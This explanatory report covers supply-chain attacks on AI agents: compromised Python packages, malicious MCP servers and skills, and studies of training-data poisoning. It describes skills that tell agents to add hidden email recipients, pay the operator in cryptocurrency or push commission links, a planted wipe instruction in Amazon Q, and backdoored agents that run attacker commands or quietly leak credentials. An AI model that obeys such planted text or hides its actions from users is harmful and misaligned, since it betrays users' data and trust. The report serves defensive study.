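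Later statements have not resolved this. On 25 November, Taylor's *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (2026) confirmed on Microsoft's behalf that someone had uploaded both versions "without authorization" and that the code repository did not contain the malware. It did not mention vibiret or say how the attacker had gained access. Microsoft had taken the repository offline as a precaution, and Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that there was still no date for its return. The Register suggested that an intruder had accessed an administrator's account at Microsoft, but KBY Technologies notes that nobody else has confirmed this.

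Taylor tells users to stay on the last clean version, 1.26.0, or to pin the parts they need to exact versions. SafeDep had warned a week earlier that staying on 1.26.0 was not enough by itself while vibiret kept its publishing rights. A fresh installation of 1.26.0 accepts newer releases of the four projects that vibiret could also publish, so the account could have reached users who had never installed a bad version. None of those projects had received a new release by 18 November, and Taylor states that the attack did not affect the framework's other Python packages.

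### The people behind the attacks

Investigators link the March attack on LiteLLM to TeamPCP. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes a group that planted malicious code in hundreds of open-source tools from late 2025 onwards and extorted money from its victims. The malware in one tool stole credentials from the developers who used it, which let the group plant malware in tools that some of those developers published. The attack spread from Trivy to LiteLLM in this way. The group also had a self-spreading program, Shai-Hulud, that automated part of the work.

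In August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of being "principal participants" in TeamPCP. The men face a combined 14 charges, and the group allegedly paid both of them in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). If the allegations are true, two people in their early twenties belonged to a group that did more visible damage to open-source software in a few months than the patient and highly skilled xz operation did.

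Estimates of that damage vary. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, writes that the group's attacks compromised more than 1,000 organisations, while Waqas (2026), in *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks*, reports more than 500,000 exposed credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. Otto's total for all the attacks is lower than Ofonagoro's figure of 2,500 organisations for LiteLLM alone. Both figures can be right, since malware may expose an organisation's credentials without anyone then breaking in. The larger figure is therefore not a reliable count of break-ins.

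The October attacker remains unidentified. It may be a member of TeamPCP who was not caught in the arrests two months earlier, or someone unconnected to the group. Krebs reports that Shai-Hulud's source code appeared online in May, so a resemblance to TeamPCP's methods is now weaker evidence of who carried out an attack.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon blames a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages and for hiding malware in packages that millions of developers use. Security companies track the group under names such as Sapphire Sleet and BlueNoroff. If Amazon is right, popular packages are already a target for at least one state-backed group as well as for criminals looking for quick money. Such a group could probably take two years to earn a maintainer's trust, but it has little reason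 to while it can get the same access by theft.

AI companies depend on the same packages as everyone else. Cluley (2026), in *Shai-Hulud hackers*, names OpenAI among the thousands of victims of TeamPCP's campaign. Being a victim could mean anything from malware on one employee's laptop to the theft of signing keys or customers' data, and it is not evidence that anyone altered a model. Integrity360's list of large companies that use LiteLLM, which includes Netflix and Stripe, is even weaker evidence of compromise, because a company that had pinned an older version would have been safe in March.

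### How far the bad versions spread

The malicious versions disappeared from the registries within hours, but the time that defenders needed varied a good deal.

| Malicious release | Time from upload to first known alarm | Time from upload to removal |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min |
| LiteLLM, October | less than 1 h 20 min | about 1 h 45 min on PyPI, 2 h 40 min for container images |
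| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 22 min | at most 33 min |
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | 4 min | about 12 min |

Telnyx, a package for a telephone and messaging service, was compromised in the same March campaign as LiteLLM. In both cases, about half the delay in stopping downloads came after the first report. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM, but took over an hour after the first one to stop the downloads. For telnyx, reports from a group of trusted users triggered an automatic quarantine, but this took even longer. The agent-framework releases were reported sooner and stopped faster once reported. That may reflect better scanning, or only that security companies watch Microsoft's packages closely. Two releases by the same attacker on the same evening are not enough to establish a trend.

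The number of downloads depended more on a package's popularity than on how long the bad versions were available. The October version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for a little over twice as long as the two bad versions of agent-framework together, but probably had more than two hundred times as many downloads. Much downloading happens without anyone deciding to install anything, because build pipelines run day and night. PyPI recommends a delay before installing new releases, for example three days. An operator who had waited three days would have avoided every version in the table.

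Removing a package from a registry also doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded. Taylor tells users of agent-framework to search their container images, local package caches and internal mirrors, and to replace every credential an affected machine could reach. An attacker who copied a cloud key during the 45 minutes can use it until someone cancels it. LiteLLM's master key was still valid more than four months after the company noticed the leak.

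An attacker doesn't need to stay hidden for long to spread a flaw widely. Within a few hours, a compromised version of LiteLLM reached tens of thousands of installations, some of them inside agents. The attackers wanted credentials, which they could copy in seconds. Someone who wanted to change how agents behave over several months would need the flaw to stay in place, and none of these compromised releases lasted a day.

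### Stolen rights and earned rights

The cases of Trivy, LiteLLM in March, telnyx and LiteLLM in October all began with a stolen or leaked credential. So did an attack in May on durabletask, another Microsoft package, which SafeDep attributes to a stolen publishing token. These five cases came from only three separate break-ins, because the theft at Trivy led to the malicious releases of telnyx and of LiteLLM in March. The agent-framework case remains unexplained, and there is no known case of a contributor who first earned a project's trust and then abused it.

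None of these thieves was an insider, because no project had knowingly given them any rights, but once they had access they could do what an insider can do. In LiteLLM's systems, the October attacker's actions looked the same as two engineers agreeing on a release. Limiting what any one maintainer can publish therefore helps against both insiders and thieves.

The agent-framework compromise is harder to classify as the work of an outsider or an insider. An outsider may have stolen an administrator's login and used it to give the vibiret account publishing rights. Or a Microsoft employee who could already add maintainers may have created the account to hide their identity. A stranger may also have persuaded someone at Microsoft to add the account, much as a stranger obtained the right to publish event-stream. Microsoft's phrase "without authorization" does little to settle this, since it would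 also describe an employee who planted malware.

Theft is the most likely of these explanations. Someone had already used a stolen token against another Microsoft package in May, although neither Read nor SafeDep found anything linking the two attacks. An employee with lasting access would also have had little reason to risk that access on malware so conspicuous that a scanner caught it in 22 minutes. But this is an inference from the attacker's behaviour. The upload records would be much better evidence, and neither Microsoft nor PyPI had released them as of 18 November.

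Maintainers have a reason to blame theft, because admitting that a colleague was hostile would be more embarrassing, and a guilty maintainer would also claim theft. This is not a serious worry for LiteLLM, since the break-in at Trivy in March had exposed many other projects to the same thieves. In October, the company published a detailed and unflattering report of its mistakes, including a key it forgot to cancel. But a statement that someone "compromised" an account is not enough to establish theft if no similar explanation of the break-in follows.

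These cases support the access premise because the attackers bypassed the maintainers' review. In March and November they uploaded their code directly to the registry, and in October they approved it themselves. The objection to the premise was that maintainers of popular components seldom accept a stranger's work without close review. That may be true of LiteLLM and Microsoft, but it did not protect their users.

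The cases are much weaker evidence about patient insiders. Malware that steals credentials from every machine it reaches is easy to notice, because it contacts an unfamiliar address from thousands of places and security companies scan new releases for such code. A patient insider could instead plant a small weakness that does nothing on most machines, as the xz attacker tried to do. The xz backdoor and event-stream's malicious dependency both lasted for weeks, so the fast removals of 2026 don't show how long a less noticeable flaw would last. If insiders are better at staying hidden, counts of known attacks will also understate how common they are. But such insiders may be very rare, because an attacker who can quickly steal a maintainer's token has little need to spend two years becoming a maintainer.

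## Tools and written instructions that agents load

The malware in LiteLLM and agent-framework did its damage as code, without involving the model. People who supply an agent's tools and skills can also do harm through written instructions, because the model reads part of what they publish and may follow it.

A skill's main file, SKILL.md, describes in ordinary language when to use the skill and which commands to run. The model reads this file each time it uses the skill (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*). The program around the model then runs the commands on the user's machine with the user's permissions. Chu notes that an attacker can also hide instructions in an MCP server's tool descriptions.

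An agent's tools can cause harm through their code or their written instructions. In September 2025, the developer of an MCP server called postmark-mcp added a line of code that secretly copied users' email to him. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a skill that used written instructions to do the same thing. It instructed agents to add an extra address to outgoing messages as a hidden recipient, without asking or telling users. Searching the skill for malicious code would not have revealed this, because the behavior was specified in instructions that anyone reading them would have understood.

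Many malicious skills fall between these two. They contain instructions to download a program from somewhere else and run it. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, examined one such skill and concluded that the workflow was malicious even though nothing in the file was technically malware.

Honest authors also write risky installation commands, mostly in SKILL.md. Li and colleagues estimate that about 910 skills on one registry have such commands in SKILL.md, while about 40 have them in a separate installer script. Agent software doesn't run the installer automatically, but a model that reads the command in SKILL.md may run it.

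### How a tool or skill reaches an agent

Publishing an MCP server on npm takes an account and one command, as Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* points out. A skill's author can publish it by putting its folder in a public GitHub repository. Liu and colleagues found that the two largest sites that index such repositories, skills.rest and SkillsMP, don't vet what they list.

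ClawHub is the registry for an AI agent called OpenClaw. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that in early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there. An unofficial guide, *ClawHub*, now gives the minimum account age as 14 days. By comparison, Jia Tan needed more than a year to gain the right to publish xz.

Users find skills by searching a registry. According to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, a ClawHub listing shows the skill's owner, latest version, required permissions and automatic scan results. ClawHub added these scans after a wave of malicious skills in February 2026. OpenClaw warned users at the time that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe", and its *Security Audits* still describes the results as no guarantee. The last check is therefore for users to read the skill themselves before installing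 it.

After installation, there are even fewer checks. An MCP server on npm updates like any other package, so an operator who hasn't pinned a version may receive a harmful change without reviewing it. Fixes spread less reliably than harmful changes. After six months, Li and colleagues rechecked skills that depended on packages with known security holes. More than half had a new version, but their developers had removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of the cases checked.

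Copying makes flaws in agent skills harder to remove. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that passwords and keys deleted from 107 original repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies. They also traced one piece of malware to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

### postmark-mcp

Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses, had an MCP server in a public GitHub repository but had not published it on npm. On 15 September 2025, a developer unconnected with the company uploaded a copy to npm under the name postmark-mcp. The malicious version, 1.0.16, was released on 17 September, according to The Hacker News (2025). OSV's public vulnerability database lists the same version number (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

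The 15 versions published before the change all appeared within about two days. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, stresses that they worked properly and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Postmark describes a publisher who "built trust over 15 versions". But because the versions appeared so quickly, the case is a poor example of patiently earned trust, and the number of clean versions is a poor guide to how long anyone had relied on the package.

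Koi's estimate of the harm is also doubtful. Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads represented organisations using the tool, and so arrived at 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads over the package's life, including the clean versions. Some of those were probably automated, so 300 is more likely too high than too low.

The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but never explained the change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that he did not answer its questions either, and that installed copies kept working. He had published under his real name, according to Koi, and the copied email went to a domain that looked like another of his projects. A careful thief would have hidden his identity better. The developer could conceivably have left the line in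 after a test, though if he were innocent he would have had good reason to say so.

The package's publisher owned the copy on npm and could publish whatever he liked there, although he was not an insider at Postmark and the company had given him no rights. His package resembles crossenv, the lookalike that npm removed in 2017, except that his did what users expected at first.

Koi published its report on 25 September, eight days after the malicious release, so the three-day wait that PyPI recommends would probably not have helped.

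Lookalike tools were still appearing in June 2026, when OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded an npm package that imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database. As soon as someone installed the package, it sent out information about the computer, before any agent could use the tool.

### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant, and its extension for the editor Visual Studio Code had more than 964,000 installations by July 2025. That month, Amazon released a version containing an outsider's instruction to destroy users' data.

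*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (Amazon Web Services, 2025) is the primary account of how an outsider added code to the extension's public repository. The outsider used an access token in the extension's build system that had broader rights than it should have had. The build system then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that the planted code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent when the user opened the editor. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the agent would then have received an instruction to wipe the computer. The agent itself, not the planted code, would have done the damage, using tools it already had.

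A syntax error stopped the code from reaching the agent. AWS said no customer lost data, according to McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater", so the attack may never have been meant to work. It is unclear from AWS's bulletin whether the error was deliberate.

The hacker's account also makes the access sound more deliberate on Amazon's part than AWS's account does. In SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the hacker claims to have sent a pull request on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". If Amazon had knowingly granted those rights, the hacker would have been an insider. AWS describes a badly configured token that nobody intended to hand over. Its account is more plausible because a company has little reason to invent such an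 embarrassing mistake.

Version 1.84.0 came out on 17 July, and AWS published its bulletin on 23 July. The attacker obtained access, escaped notice before the release and reached users through an official channel, but the attack had no effect. The instruction never reached the agent, so the case doesn't show whether the agent would have obeyed it.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In February 2026, Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub registry and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The attackers presented their skills as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities and other popular kinds of tool, then told users that the skill needed another program to work. That program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious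 skills had risen to 824.

Other counts for the same registry differ widely. VPN Central reports 1,184 malicious packages from only 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677, so a large number of malicious skills can come from very few people. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a search of a historical copy of ClawHub that confirmed 76. That count is low because the researchers checked each case by hand and didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. They counted identical skills under different names separately. None of these totals measures how many users installed a malicious skill.

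Screening reduced the problem but did not end it. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted them after Unit 42 reported them. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a broader search of seven registries that found 400 malicious skills, all confirmed by hand. Of these, 262 were in three registries that already had security checks.

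Two of Unit 42's five skills worked mainly through instructions to the agent. Under letssendit's instructions, agents paid cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else and sell it at a profit. Money-radar was presented as a tool for comparing banks, brokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services. Its author instructed agents to fetch a product list from the author's website before answering any financial question, and always to give users the links that earned the author a commission. By editing the list, the author could change what agents recommended without publishing a new version, so pinning the skill to one version would not have kept its advice from changing.

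The ClawHub attackers published their own skills under their own accounts, so they didn't need to be insiders or to have anyone accept their work into an existing project. The access premise therefore holds almost automatically for skills, and the difficulty for an attacker is getting people to install one.

### What the registry studies measured

To count deliberately malicious skills, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 entries from skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026. An automatic search for suspicious code and instructions reduced these to 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all entries. One actor made 85 of the 157, each imitating a different brand.

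The true number is higher. The researchers also read 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the tests had missed, which suggests about 80 missed attacks in total. Most of the others contained code that never ran during the test, so there may be more.

Li and colleagues asked how many skills have flaws that their authors left by mistake. Their November 2026 study covers all 48,682 skills on ClawHub as of March. The attacker they consider plants text in a web page, document or email that the agent later reads, but can't change the skill itself. After reading the text, the agent may pass a harmful command to a skill that fails to check its input.

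They found at least one confirmed flaw in 381 skills (0.78%). These can't be added to the 157 malicious skills (0.16%), and the two rates don't show that carelessness is five times as common as malice, because the studies cover different registries and a flaw gives some third person an opportunity to attack, whereas a malicious skill is itself the attack. The two categories could also overlap. Li and colleagues recognised malice by visible signs, such as a hidden purpose or data sent to an unrelated address, so an author who deliberately planted an ordinary-looking mistake would count as careless.

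Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 skills from SkillsMP and found 520 that exposed passwords or keys, 83 of them on purpose. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills, and that the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026.

| Source | Skills examined | What was counted | Result |
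|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 824 (under 7.7%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two index sites | Malicious skills, confirmed after running them | 157 (0.16%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 sampled from SkillsMP | Malicious skills that expose credentials | 83 (0.49%) |
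| ESET, as reported by Palmer | 900,000 in public repositories | Skills blocked as malicious | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |
| Li and colleagues | 48,682 on ClawHub | Skills with a confirmed unintended flaw | 381 (0.78%) |

Koi's percentages are so high because one campaign was flooding a small, new registry. They are a poor estimate for skills in general.

### Why automatic counts overstate the risk

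The most alarming figures come from static analysis, which searches code and text for dangerous patterns without running anything. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of this kind that found a vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. But a legitimate skill may also read a password or contact a website, so static analysis can flag it too. In the study by Liu and colleagues, static analysis flagged about 27 skills for every one they confirmed as malicious.

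Using static analysis, Li and colleagues could identify exact package versions for 3,128 skills. About half of these, 1,555, depended on a version with a known, unintended security flaw, but input from an agent could reach the vulnerable part of the package in only 47. The others often never used the package, or used a different part of it.

Flaws in the skill authors' own code were more serious. Static analysis flagged 848 skills, and hand review confirmed flaws in 315 of them. When the researchers fed harmless test attacks directly to 22 flagged skills, 21 of the attacks worked.

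They then gave 200 flagged skills to a live agent and planted test commands in the material it read. The agent ran the planted command in 97 cases, or 48.5%. But in nearly all of these, the command ran in the agent's own command line before the skill had started, and in 56 of them manual review had already shown that the skill lacked the suspected flaw. The attack went through a flaw in the skill itself in only 10 of the 200 cases.

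The 5% is a minimum, because another 18 skills might have failed if all the packages they needed had been installed. The tests also used gpt-4o-mini, which is far weaker than the models in current agents, so neither rate is a good guide to how agents behave today. The gap between the two rates is more informative, because it shows that many of the attacks blamed on skills would have worked without any flaw in a skill.

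Running skills can also reveal problems that reading them misses. Li and colleagues confirmed only 22 skills that print a password or key where the model can read it. Chen and colleagues ran the skills in their smaller sample and found hundreds of such leaks. The studies used different registries, which may explain part of the gap, but some secrets appear only when a program runs.

### A new risk or the old one with more permissions

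Chu argues that some threats to agents, including hidden instructions in tool descriptions, have no direct equivalent in traditional software security. Unit 42 also thinks that skills pose a different kind of threat from npm or PyPI packages. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which analyses 703 malicious skills found in public use, supports the opposite view. In 607 of them, the attackers used the same trick, a fake prerequisite, and the study calls the dominant pattern "conventional malware wearing an agent delivery frame". Koi also describes skills as "just software with a trust wrapper".

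These attacks differ in how much they depend on a model reading the text. The line in postmark-mcp would have copied email sent by any program that used it. Most of the ClawHub malware would have infected the computer of a person who followed the instructions by hand. The Amazon Q attacker got in by a familiar route, a token with too many permissions, but needed an agent to carry out the destructive instruction. The hidden recipient in the email skill and the biased advice in money-radar work only if a model follows the text.

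By this test, the new part of the risk is real but has been small so far. Only 24 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed tried to override the agent's existing instructions, and eight of those also downloaded and ran outside code. In the same study, 84.2% of the weaknesses in these skills were in SKILL.md, but this is weak evidence that most attacks target the model. Many of those weaknesses are ordinary commands to download malware, and more than half of all the weaknesses come from the one actor who imitated brands.

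Past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones, since criminals have little reason to try new methods while old ones still work. Agents also make the old methods easier. A fake prerequisite used to require a person to open a command line and paste in a command, but an agent that can run commands could do this without the person noticing. Whether the agent would run the command depends on the model's judgement, which varies between models and may improve.

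A skill inherits the user's rights, as does an ordinary npm package that a developer installs. Skills have more access only because people connect agents to their email, accounts and saved logins. Limiting those connections would help against both harmful code and harmful instructions.

Reviewing instructions requires a different kind of judgement from reviewing code. If a program sends passwords to a stranger, a reviewer can be fairly sure that something is wrong. But many honest websites use commission links, and an instruction to use them is harmful mainly if users believe they are getting impartial advice. To judge a skill like money-radar, a reviewer therefore has to know what its users were led to expect.

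## Poisoned training data

A cautious user can read a skill's instructions before installing it, but nobody can read all the text a language model learned from, and most operators don't know what that text contained. Someone who plants material in that text doesn't have to put anything on an operator's machine, because the operator installs the resulting flaw along with the model.

Most research on data poisoning concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce this behavior.

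Ordinary bad data, such as spam and errors, makes a model somewhat worse in general, without any trigger and often without anyone intending it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this by corrupting a known share ε of the training text and comparing each model with a clean one. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was roughly Cεᵃ, where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. This damage grows with the share of bad data and shows up in ordinary tests. A developer who runs only those tests may miss a backdoor, which can leave the scores unchanged.

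Hidden instructions in a web page or skill affect a model only while it is reading them, and deleting the page or skill ends the attack. A backdoor is part of the model's weights, so it remains after the poisoned page is deleted, and every copy of the model contains it.

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, developers use much smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn the model into an assistant or agent. These datasets contain good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), or tasks that a program can score (reinforcement learning).

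In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors they had trained into models could survive safety training. But they controlled the training. Later experiments have tested how much an attacker could achieve by contributing only some of the data.

### 250 documents for a simple backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). Most trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and some of the smaller ones trained on half or twice as much. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to make the model write gibberish whenever it read a trigger phrase.

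The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough for it to work reliably at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack still worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

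The researchers also tested a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. They then trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

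Gibberish output is easy to measure and does little harm. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and followed it through the whole training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that works through a computer's command line. When the backdoor activated, the agent issued a command that would run the attacker's program on the user's machine.

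They compared two triggers: a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, and everyday text that could appear in a user's own request. They tested the agents on about 1,000 prompts for each trigger and ran every prompt 32 times. The results below are averages over three training runs, measured after all post-training.

| Model size (parameters) | Everyday trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Everyday trigger: single try | Rare trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger: single try |
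|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try figures because a deployed agent may meet a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for the everyday trigger, but repetition helped less with the rare one. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each independent try, the backdoor would have fired at least once on about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²). It fired on only 10.5% of them, so most successes came from a small number of prompts.

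The poison caused the behaviour. Models trained on clean data never issued the command. After post-training, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent. They also scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

The strength of the backdoor varied a lot between training runs that differed only by chance. With the rare trigger, the three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model gave rates from 3.8% to 20.0% over 32 tries. The design of the poisoned documents mattered even more. The table gives results for the more effective of two designs. With the other design, the largest model reached only 3.2% on the everyday trigger and 0.0% on the rare one.

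The researchers also tested smaller amounts of poison on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, in one run each. With 50,000 documents, the backdoor fired at least once on 0.8% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, it fired at least once on 1.4% of prompts, or on 0.07% of individual tries (about 22 out of 32,000). More poison should not make a backdoor weaker, so the difference is probably due to chance. But the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the 1.4% looks like a real, though very weak, effect.

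### Comparing the two amounts

The 0.1% in the main experiment is roughly 500,000 documents, about 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, the backdoor did not fire after post-training in any of five runs.

The main reason is probably that one backdoor only required the model to write gibberish, while the other required the agent to produce a particular command in a format it had not seen during pretraining, after three further stages of training on clean data.

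The documents also differed in length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 contained about 50,000 and 2,500 contained about 500,000. Measured in tokens, the smallest amount of poison that had any lasting effect on the 4-billion-parameter agent was close to the amount that produced gibberish. But Souly and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how many training steps contain poison, in which case the number of documents would matter more than their length.

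Neither number therefore applies to every backdoor. The first study does not show that 250 web pages could take over an agent, and the second does not show that an attacker always needs half a million.

### Getting text into the training data

In both experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An outsider would have to publish it and hope it ended up in the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments posted under web pages. They replaced comments in archived pages with their own text, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the public filters that prepare an open model's training data.

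Comment systems appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for format, language and quality. An attempt on a random page would therefore have a 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, chance of success.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Getting 500,000 documents in would require trying about 385 million pages, and a campaign of that size would be much harder to hide from site owners and the people who prepare the data.

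Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of a web archive is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to one recent training dataset. But this comparison assumes the attacker tries to post on every page in the archive. The estimate may also be too high because some sites have protections against automated posting that aren't visible in an archived page. And it is based on one public set of filters, while AI companies' own filters may be stricter or looser.

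Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia, not just through comments. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

### Poisoned examples of agents at work

Developers often train an agent on traces, which are step-by-step records of another agent doing similar tasks. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned such traces so that an agent trained on them would send users' private information to an attacker's server when it encountered a trigger.

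In a customer-service test with 4,000 clean traces, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, 80 produced an attack success rate of about 1%, and 100 produced a rate of 97%. In a web-browsing test with about 45,000 examples, 225 poisoned examples was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 produced a success rate of 99%. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

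In another version of the experiment, the attacker had no access to the dataset. Developers often let a strong "teacher" model browse websites and use tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper model on the records. The researchers put hidden instructions in some of the pages and tool results that the teacher read. The teacher sometimes followed them, and the records of this became training examples. Training raised the rate at which the cheaper model followed the same instructions from 17% to 100% in the customer-service tasks and from 41% to 92% in the web tasks. The trigger here was the hidden instruction itself, so the training mainly made an existing weakness worse.

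Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, considered an attacker who publishes a whole model. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations per run. The successful versions sent out the user's credentials while doing the requested work, without mentioning it in their replies. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached the 90% success rate the researchers required. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on chance, and four runs with the same amounts of data and almost identical training results had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

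The threshold was much higher than in the customer-service test, although both backdoors leaked private data. The number of poisoned examples needed seems to depend on the trigger, the task and the training method. But in both studies it was between about 100 and 1,000, far below the 500,000 documents in the main experiment by Hu and colleagues. Post-training data is also used later in an agent's development, so fewer stages follow that might remove the poison.

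### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The most capable models are far larger than any poisoned in these studies, so the risk to them depends on how the effects of poisoning change with model size. The studies have conflicting results on this.

| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Planted behaviour | Amount of poison | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Gibberish after a trigger | Same number of documents, growing clean data | Little or none |
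| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Harmful command after a trigger | Same number of documents, same clean data | Much stronger backdoor |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Preference for one company, no trigger | Same share of growing data | Less of the preference left after fine-tuning |
| Boisvert and colleagues | 3 to 32 billion | Data leak after a trigger | 200 traces | 47% success at 3 billion, over 99% from 7 billion |

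Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. At a poison rate of 0.1%, this raised the models' preference for the favoured company by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. Fine-tuning on clean instructions then removed most of the effect, leaving a shift of 7.4 points in the smallest model (about 40% of the original) and 2.6 points in the largest (about 14%).

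The amount of training data could explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their smallest model got about 167 tokens per parameter and their largest only 25. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at about 40. The apparent effect of model size in Hu and colleagues' study may therefore partly be an effect of how long each model trained relative to its size. Halder and colleagues found that both factors changed how sensitive a model was to bad data, although they did not test backdoors.

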